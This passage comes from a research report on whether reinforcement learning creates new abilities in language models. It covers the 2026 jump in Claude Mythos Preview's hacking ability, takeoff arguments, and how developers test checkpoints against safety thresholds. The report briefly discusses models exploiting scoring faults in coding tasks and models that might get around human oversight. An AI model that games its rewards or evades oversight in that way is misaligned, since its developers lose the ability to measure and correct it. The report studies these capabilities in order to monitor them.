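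Another reply, from Cai and colleagues, adds a few worked solutions to reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows one way to overcome the barrier, but the worked solutions supplied the steps that the models had been missing. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

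Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (August 2026) attributed the limit to sparse rewards rather than to reinforcement learning itself in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation or to solve one AIME problem. The dense reward for the quotation depended on the number of single-character changes needed to correct the model's output. For the AIME problem, another language model gave credit for each of five intermediate results.

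| Task and model | Success before training | After outcome reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10% | Nearly 50% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10% | 92% |
| AIME problem, same model after training to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dense reward clearly helped, but these results don't refute Yue and colleagues. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 128 attempts, so by their measure it could already solve the problem. In the one case in the table that started from zero, the model still never reached the right answer. Its dense reward rose to about 0.6, so it had learned some of the intermediate steps, but the success rate alone would not have shown this. The researchers also tested each model on the same quotation or problem it had trained on, so the experiment is more about finding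 one answer than about gaining a general ability.

The starting rate doesn't fully determine the result, either. Clay and colleagues found that another model, which initially produced the quotation 3.5% of the time, reached 99.9% with the outcome reward alone after a plateau of about 40 steps. The AIME model started from a similar rate but reached only 10% with the outcome reward.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a model has gained a new capability when it only becomes more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves these simple steps, and that this produces long chains of reasoning that the original model did not have. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would nearly always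 all fail. If training on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the long problem 36% of the time.

### What the starting point has to contain

Training with an outcome reward can also produce abilities that were never rewarded. Sun and colleagues used a pass/fail reward to train a model to write simulations of bouncing balls in several separate kinds of scene, such as rotating containers, moving containers and changes in gravity. Its success rate stayed near zero for about 200 steps and then jumped to about 70%. The trained model also solved 60% to 70% of scenes that combined two of these features, compared with almost none before training, although it had never trained on such combinations. Similarly, in the graph experiments, the helper model that solved 65% of the hard graphs had trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes.

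These abilities are by-products of training that had rewarded their precursors on other tasks. The bouncing-ball model solved almost none of the scenes in which special starting conditions make a ball repeat exactly the same path. Those scenes call for a different kind of solution, for which the precursors were not enough.

None of these experiments shows that rewarding only the final answer can build a complex ability from precursor skills that had never been rewarded. The models either succeeded sometimes from the start, which gave training something to reinforce, or had help from partial credit, easier tasks or worked solutions. Even the hardest tasks used skills from pretraining. But developers don't have to reward the precursors with the target ability in mind, or even know which ones matter. Training on a broad mixture of ordinary problems may reward the right precursors by accident.

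How low the starting success rate can be also depends on how many attempts a developer runs. At one success in a million attempts, a run with 768 attempts per step would take about 1,300 steps to produce its first success, longer than most of these experiments lasted. With a hundred times as many attempts per step, it would take about 13 steps. The models in these studies had at most 32 billion weights, and most had fewer than ten billion. A task that gives no reward in a small experiment could therefore be learnable in a much larger training run.

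## Frontier models: the argument from human evolution and the 2026 jump in hacking ability

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. Nobody outside the companies that train them can rerun the training with some rewards removed, so outsiders have only tests of the finished models and predictions about how such models' abilities would grow. The most debated predictions start from human evolution.

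### Christiano's argument for steady progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that human evolution is a misleading guide to AI progress. He was responding to the argument that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear power stations, so if a small change to an ape's brain could make that much difference, a small change to an AI system might too.

Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for inventing technology or passing on knowledge. Selecting for one thing can leave others far from their best, so simple changes could have greatly improved these abilities but would have brought little benefit at the time. Once the abilities began to matter in the human line, those changes could spread quickly. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning. They adopt a simple improvement as soon as they find it, so few unused improvements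 build up, and usefulness should grow fairly steadily.

Christiano also argued, more generally, that someone can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before anyone builds the best one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year.

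*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits the comparison with chimpanzees into two premises and questions both. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along, but nobody can rerun evolution to test this. The second is that developers will continually optimise for whatever makes AI more capable. For dangerous abilities, the second premise is the weaker one, because developers may not be optimising for them. Christiano himself wrote that features of a technology nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". If a company trains a model to program and the model learns to hack as a by-product, his argument predicts steady progress in programming but allows a jump in hacking.

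### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the essay passage by passage in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He agreed that evolution had not selected apes for the ability to do science. The brain that lets people build a reactor evolved for chipping stone axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans.

But he concluded that a fairly small addition to an ape's brain must have been enough to open up a very wide range of abilities, because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. That is a fact about which designs are possible, so it holds whatever the designer's goal. AI developers could also come across a design like that, and earlier systems with 95% of the same technology might have had less than a tenth of the effect.

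Yudkowsky gave several examples of small differences with large effects. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech", but they have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 but keeps growing at 1.001. No cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

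The argument is weakest when it moves from the existence of such a design to the claim that AI development will reach it abruptly. Human evolution is a single case, which shows that a broad jump is possible but not how likely one is in neural networks. Yudkowsky accepted that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim for general ability, and that gradient descent tends somewhat more towards gradual progress. His prediction is also hard to test, because he expected that people could always point to earlier systems that had foreshadowed the change, however sudden it was.

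Both men treat the human ability to develop technology as a by-product of selection for something else, like the simulated glucose-eaters' ability to live on other foods. They disagree about what happens when someone selects for such an ability directly.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* rejects the comparison between human evolution and AI training altogether. Evolution searched over brains, and each brain started learning from scratch, took billions of learning steps and died before evolution took its next step. Progress had to speed up sharply once culture let each generation build on what the previous one had learned. An AI network already keeps what it has learned from one training step to the next. If this is right, the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks, and its size is weak evidence about AI under either man's interpretation.

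### What training rewarded in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. In the system card, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic described a "striking leap" in many scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company was most worried about hacking.

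Anthropic says it did not aim for the jump in hacking ability. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, the abilities "emerged from general improvements in code understanding and reasoning rather than targeted training". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks and that the skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

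Even the stronger version does not mean that the precursors went unrewarded. Training in coding rewards the debugging skills that hacking also depends on. Pretraining probably rewarded some of the target ability too. The internet contains a lot of writing about security flaws, and *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, notes that the model's training data included public internet text.

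*From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, a post on a personal blog, proposes a more specific mechanism. Coding tasks used in reinforcement learning often have scoring faults that a model can exploit to earn reward without doing the task. The post argues that every such fault trains the model to look for ways to break a system's rules. This could have happened, but it is conjecture. Developers also try to find and fix these faults, and only someone with Anthropic's training records could tell how much reward the model earned by exploiting them.

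The explanation that training on ordinary programming rewarded most of the precursors is more convincing, because it fits Anthropic's account and needs no unusual mechanism. A direct test, similar to the Avida experiment, would be to train the same model again without debugging tasks and see whether the hacking ability still appears. This would be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

### How far ahead of the trend

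A successful attack requires finding a weakness in software and then exploiting it to make the software do something its owner has not authorised. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at these two abilities separately. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). At the earlier pace, a model would have reached this score around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

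The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million worth of free use, so much of the rise could have come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a software library already heavily checked, including with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

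This difference is roughly what one would expect if training on programming had rewarded the precursors. Finding flaws is close to debugging, which developers have rewarded for years, while exploiting them is further from ordinary programming. But measurement could also explain the difference, because the best models were near the maximum score on every public benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code.

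Tests that give credit for intermediate steps show how much of the ability earlier models already had. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two newer benchmarks built mainly by academic researchers, and calls the jump in ability "a step-change". One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 repaired flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and checks for 16 intermediate abilities on the way to full control. The other, ExploitGym, covers 898 repaired flaws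 in widely used software and counts only complete successes.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated attack: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI's simulated attack: complete successes in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
| ExploitBench: flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: successes within two hours, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |

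The first two rows describe the same attempts. The average number of steps rose by about a third, while complete successes went from none to three in ten. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, averages of 16 and 22 steps would correspond to success rates of about 95.4% and 97.6% per step. The newer model would then have failed about half as often at each step. The steps are probably not equally hard, because at 95.4% Opus 4.6 would have completed about two of its ten attempts, and it completed none. Still, much of the jump in complete successes may reflect a moderate gain in reliability at each step.

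ExploitBench shows a similar build-up. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress on the next stage. Only Mythos Preview regularly got past the browser's main internal barrier, which it did in over half of the cases. One other model gained full control on two flaws, with the help of specially built software. The jump in full control was therefore large, but some of the intermediate abilities had appeared one model earlier. Anthropic itself ran the tests of the Claude models, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

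A third benchmark adds up the simulated money a model could steal through flaws in financial programs. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues report that this total has grown exponentially at a steady rate across Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, doubling every 0.7 months, compared with every 1.1 months before. So a model that jumps ahead on one measure can still fit a fast but steady trend on another. However, this benchmark contained only 12 cases, and a few large ones can make up most of the total.

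### How long a task models can complete

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its success rate is 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI allowed every model only 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

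In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Leaving out any single model moved the later estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not measure by how much, because its longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results do not establish how well the models would do against a well-defended system.

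### A jump between models or within one training run

All these comparisons are between finished models. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 may differ in size, data and amount of training. If hacking ability grew smoothly in both training runs but the second run went much further, outsiders would see a jump between the two releases. They would see the same jump if the ability had appeared within a few days in the middle of the second run, so they cannot tell from the published scores which happened.

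Tests of two versions of the same model come a little closer. Epoch AI had results for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for the version that Glasswing members received in April. The early checkpoint was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which helps explain why some people saw no leap. The April version was much stronger, so a substantial part of the lead over GPT-5.5 appeared between the two checkpoints.

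AISI also tested a later checkpoint, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier checkpoint. It completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while the earlier checkpoint failed every time. These counts are small enough that, if the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five in the first test and one time in ten in the second. Epoch AI's comparison covers more tests and is better evidence that the model improved between checkpoints, but we can't tell from two checkpoints whether it improved gradually.

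*Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Anthropic had an early version in internal use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic could have tested many checkpoints during those weeks and earlier, and developers' safety frameworks call for some such testing, but outsiders have not seen a continuous record.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws a chart by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, showing how Anthropic's released and unreleased models score on a general capability index. Two unreleased models have the same dates as released ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be checkpoints of a single pretrained network. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The full series fits a single jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The small differences within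 pairs suggest that checkpoints close together are usually similar in general ability, though a narrow ability such as hacking could still change much faster than the index.

### Testing the two predictions

Christiano's argument implies that abilities developers optimise for will stay closer to their trends than abilities they don't. Developers certainly optimise for software engineering. Using METR's measurements, AISI calculated that time horizons in software engineering were doubling every 4.2 months excluding Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months including it, so that trend hardly changed, while hacking ability rose well above its trend.

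This fits Christiano's argument, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Adding one model rarely changes a fitted trend by much, even if the model is far above it. Mythos Preview was also ahead in general ability. On Anthropic's internal index it was about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was roughly five months ahead. Epoch AI's figure for hacking was seven months, with an interval of 3 to 13 months. The two leads are therefore not clearly different, and hacking may have improved along with general ability.

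Yudkowsky's argument fits the ExploitBench results for full control. Earlier models had many of the component skills but never achieved full control, as he would expect of a system just short of a threshold. But those skills were visible in graded tests, and a rival company's model was only a few months behind on Epoch AI's index. In June, Anthropic's next model of the same type, Mythos 5, was only modestly better at hacking. In these tests, at least, the jump did not immediately lead to runaway growth like that of a nuclear pile past its critical point.

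Both men made predictions about AI as a whole and its effect on the world, so one ability in one model cannot show which of them is right. The case does support their shared view that selecting for one set of abilities can produce another that nobody was aiming for.

### The pretraining-loss record

If progress is smoothest in whatever developers optimise, it should be very smooth in pretraining loss, which the first stage of training minimises directly. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

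Yang Liang (2026), in a summary for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | What models could do |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Reason effectively in written steps |
| Below 0.80 | Transformative work in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solve a series of long-open mathematical problems |
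| 0.68 to 0.70 (projected) | New abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

OpenAI drew up this list after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. A developer with a perfect forecast of the loss still could not have known from it that hacking ability would change so much below 0.80.

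The loss also departed from its earlier trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the first rate and about eight and a half months at the second.

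Part of the bend may be an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The figures also may not correct for a change in how newer models divide text into tokens. *Don't Worry About the Vase* considers an artefact possible but unlikely.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The loss would then have dropped quickly as the company caught up. gw does not claim that this is certainly true, but argues that it should be the default explanation.

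If gw is right, someone who knows how much computing power and which methods a training run will use may still be able to predict the loss. Kaplan writes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Outsiders usually know only the dates, and they would have been badly wrong if they had extended the trend line from 2025.

Loss and ability have also moved separately. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. *Don't Worry About the Vase* attributes nearly all of that progress to later stages of training and to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke its trend while two general capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*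 (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts each token better may gain less from writing a long answer.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much progress is not reflected in lower pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, general capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). About half of their progress therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov warns that this may not hold for the leading companies' models.

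General capability indices have also had breaks in trend. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated since 2023. The best description was a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the break came at different times for different companies, with OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubling in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, and part of Anthropic's recent acceleration is the delayed effect of the same change in training. A chart of the best model from any company would show when the leader changed pace but hide the later change at a company still catching up.

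## Methods for tracking capabilities during training

A developer, unlike outsiders, can test its checkpoints to find out whether an ability grew steadily or appeared within a few days, but it must test enough of them and test for the right thing.

### What safety frameworks require

The leading developers have published safety frameworks based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. Early versions scheduled tests by increases in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. For example, tripling both computing power and efficiency increases effective compute 9-fold.

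The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how these numbers disappeared. An October 2024 revision required comprehensive tests after every 4-fold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after pretraining, and dropped a safety margin equal to a 6-fold increase. Because that margin was larger than the interval between tests, a model that passed one round should still have been below the threshold at the next. But in a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not give confident predictions of the margin. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

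Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets no interval for tests during training and no numerical margin. It took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. That determination may come long after the ability appeared. None of the policy's four thresholds is for hacking, the ability in which Mythos Preview made its largest jump.

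OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 revision dropped that interval. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. The accompanying *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight.

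These rules are changing quickly. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn adds that each senior leader who reviews the documentation can veto the run, and that training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Under these guidelines,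 decisions about a run trigger the review, rather than a fixed amount of compute.

Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every 6-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The September 2025 version relies on "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model can reach the critical level between two rounds of tests.

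The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to choose and justify trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute or stage of development. Signatories must also estimate when they will reach the next tier of risk and leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that tests understate what a model can do. Developers set the numbers for these requirements themselves.

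### How often tests would have to come

Suppose an ability rises from near zero to near full within a 1.2-fold increase in compute, and tests come at each 4-fold increase. If the rise is equally likely to start anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test falls within it is

ln 1.2 / ln 4 = 0.182 / 1.386 ≈ 13%

| Compute increase between tests | Chance that a test falls within the rise | Tests per 10-fold increase in compute |
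|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 10% | 1.3 |
| 4-fold | 13% | 1.7 |
| 2-fold | 26% | 3.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 45% | 5.7 |
| 1.2-fold | 100% | 12.6 |

When tests are spaced at 4-fold increases in compute, one test usually shows almost none of the ability and the next shows all of it. By then the model has typically used about 1.8 times the compute it needed to reach the full ability. An alert threshold at half the dangerous score would not help, because the score passes it during the same short rise.

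If a developer tests a model each time the total amount of training grows 4-fold, the last two tests in a 100-day run at constant speed fall on day 25 and day 100. An ability that emerged between day 50 and day 60 would go undetected until day 100. Testing at every 1.2-fold increase would detect it sooner, but would take about 25 tests between day 1 and day 100.

Automated tests can be run often, but thorough ones cannot. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because more frequent testing left its teams too little time to test well. Interpreting results takes time too. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did. A sensible schedule would run automated tests at short intervals and start thorough ones as soon as the automated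 results change.

The factor of 1.2 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual factor for a dangerous ability in a frontier model. In the Pythia models, copying went from very weak to very good between one and two billion tokens. If tests were run at every 4-fold increase, there would be about a 50% chance of one falling within a rise that spans a doubling.

### What 3,000 failures rule out

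Failing every trial of a test also doesn't rule out a low but nonzero success rate. If a model's success rate is p, the chance that it fails 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so 3,000 straight failures show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below about 1 in a million would take three million straight failures.

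A capability that appears in 1 of 1,000 attempts can be harmless in a product but still frequent enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. In the earlier example with 768 attempts per step, the rate climbed from 0.1% to 10% in about 28 steps, which would take about two hours at the speed of Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiments. A clean test result from before a reinforcement learning run is therefore weak evidence about the model a day later, so testing should continue during the run.

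The trials also have to be independent. A hundred attempts at each of 30 tasks make 3,000 trials, but if the model can solve only 1% of all such tasks, a sample of 30 contains no solvable task about 74% of the time. Evaluators would then have to add tasks to find the ability, because more attempts at the same 30 would not reveal it.

### Measuring rare successes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces a fixed number of attempts with a method called PassUntil. The model attempts a task until it succeeds a set number of times, and the success rate is that number divided by the total number of attempts.

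Suppose the success rates at three successive checkpoints are 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. A test with 100 attempts per checkpoint will probably record no successes. PassUntil would show the rate rising tenfold at each checkpoint, which gives the developer reason to expect about 1% at the next. Before training a model with 2.4 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used measurements from smaller models to predict how well it would write programs, and were off by only 0.05%. But they also found a task on which success rates accelerated more than the usual scaling formula allows. On such a task, a developer who extrapolated from small models would expect the ability to appear later than it does.

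The rarer success is, the more attempts are needed to measure its rate. If a model succeeds 0.001% of the time, getting ten successes takes about a million attempts and gives an estimate with a typical error of about a third. That is practical for short programs but not for long hacking tasks. At AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, even 3,000 attempts would use 7.5 billion tokens.

False alarms come from lucky guesses and faulty checkers. If the true success rate is 1 in 100,000 and a checker wrongly accepts 1 answer in 10,000, it will produce ten false successes for every real one. So somebody has to read the successful attempts, as Yue and colleagues did with hard mathematics problems. The developer also has to know which ability to look for and have an automatic way to recognise success. Partial successes, such as the intermediate steps counted in AISI's simulated attack, are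 more common and so take fewer attempts to measure, but measuring them requires even more knowledge of how the ability works.

### Predicting an ability by fine-tuning smaller models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that a model too weak to do a task from a few examples in its prompt can often do it after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). With fine-tuning, the ability first appears in weaker models, and training on more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

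"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" shows that fine-tuning on a task can make an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. The method is to fine-tune small models on different amounts of data and fit a curve to how far the point where the ability appears moves. Extending the curve back to almost no data predicts when an ordinary model, without fine-tuning, will acquire the ability. In tests on four standard benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed, the method could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

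Anthropic used to leave a four-fold interval between tests, so when the method works, it can cover the gap found in the first calculation. But it works only "in some cases", which is a serious limit. Developers can't yet tell beforehand whether a new ability will be predictable, and four benchmarks are too few to estimate how often the method raises a false alarm or misses something.

The method needs many fine-tuning runs, but on small models, so it should take little compute compared with a frontier training run. It also needs a set of worked examples, so the developer must understand the ability in detail. If the ability is dangerous, the examples and the fine-tuned models are also dangerous. The prediction covers only further pretraining, so an ability that comes mainly from reinforcement learning could appear earlier than predicted.

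### Short reinforcement learning runs from saved checkpoints

A more direct way to find out what a checkpoint could soon learn is to train it briefly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion weights. The paper defines a checkpoint's reachability as what further training can attain from it under fixed limits on the method and amount of training.

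The main task was a set of newly generated arithmetic word problems. From each checkpoint, Mao and colleagues ran 500 steps of reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. One was an ordinary outcome reward for correct answers. The other was decided by a coin flip, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to earn it. They proved that such random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so if the model improves anyway, it can't have learned the answers from the reward.

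| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Average gain, correct answers rewarded | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | Low | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Five billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

Mid-training follows pretraining and uses a smaller, selected mixture of high-quality and task-focused text. Mao and colleagues call the three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

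The second row matters most for a developer. Testing that checkpoint would have shown an accuracy of 2.5%, but 500 steps of training raised it to between 61.5% and 90.5%. Accuracy was also a poor guide to which checkpoints could improve. Two checkpoints both scored 3.5%, but with the same reward for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

Random rewards were less useful as an early warning. They produced large gains only in mid-training, when the ordinary score had already begun to rise, and not reliably. At the checkpoint in the last row, four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%, while the others gained much less or nothing. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of them. Some of this variation must be chance, because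 each checkpoint had only eight runs and their results were so uneven. Still, a developer who had tested only one or two checkpoints could easily have missed the change.

Random rewards also provide evidence about where a gain comes from. In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues recorded one set of answers and coin-flip rewards and used it to train both the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint. When the answers came from the mid-training checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average, while the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9. Because both were trained on the same material, the difference in gains came from the models.

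Mao and colleagues also trained a mid-training checkpoint on prompts in which random tokens replaced the arithmetic problem. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they didn't. A model can't practise arithmetic on a prompt that contains no problem, so this training must mostly have changed how the model answered. They acknowledge that the mechanism could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing each token. In that case, the model would already have had the ability, and showing it a few worked examples might have revealed this with much less effort.

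Shallow gains like these would be false alarms when testing whether the model has learned new arithmetic, but much less so for a developer who wants to know what the model could do after a little more training, particularly if reinforcement learning is the next stage.

The method closely resembles the replay experiments in Avida, in that researchers restart from saved points and find large differences in potential between starting points that perform equally well. But replays keep the original conditions, so they estimate how likely the original process was to produce the ability, whereas reinforcement learning from a pretraining checkpoint measures what a different kind of training could bring out. Mao and colleagues also used four to eight runs per checkpoint, where Ferguson and Ofria used 50. Four successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 16% to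 84%. Some of the paper's comparisons, including the one between the two checkpoints that scored 3.5%, use the best run, whose score tends to rise with the number of runs. The share of runs that pass a fixed score would be closer to potentiation and easier to compare.

The test requires considerable computing power. At the speed of Sun and colleagues' runs with a four-billion-weight model, 500 steps would occupy 16 processors for a day and a half, so four runs from one checkpoint would take about 96 processor-days. A frontier model would need far more, although a developer could limit the test to a few checkpoints and abilities. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the company's use of computing power, so developers will accept extra computation for safety measures they consider necessary.

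The results also depend on which task the developer chooses. Rewarding correct answers brought the OLMo-2 checkpoint at 462 billion tokens to 97.5% on questions about invented facts but only 8.5% on the arithmetic problems, so a gain on one task is weak evidence about another. Testing for hacking ability this way would mean training a model to hack, which requires secure containment. The experiments also covered only simple arithmetic, short programs and fact lookup, so it is unclear how well 500 training steps would reveal an ability that takes many steps to carry out.

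### Internal measures of developmental stages

The methods above test behaviour, before or after extra training, while developmental interpretability tracks the internal parts of a network as they form. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* likens examining a finished model to an autopsy, and argues that tracking development could let developers notice the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene during training.

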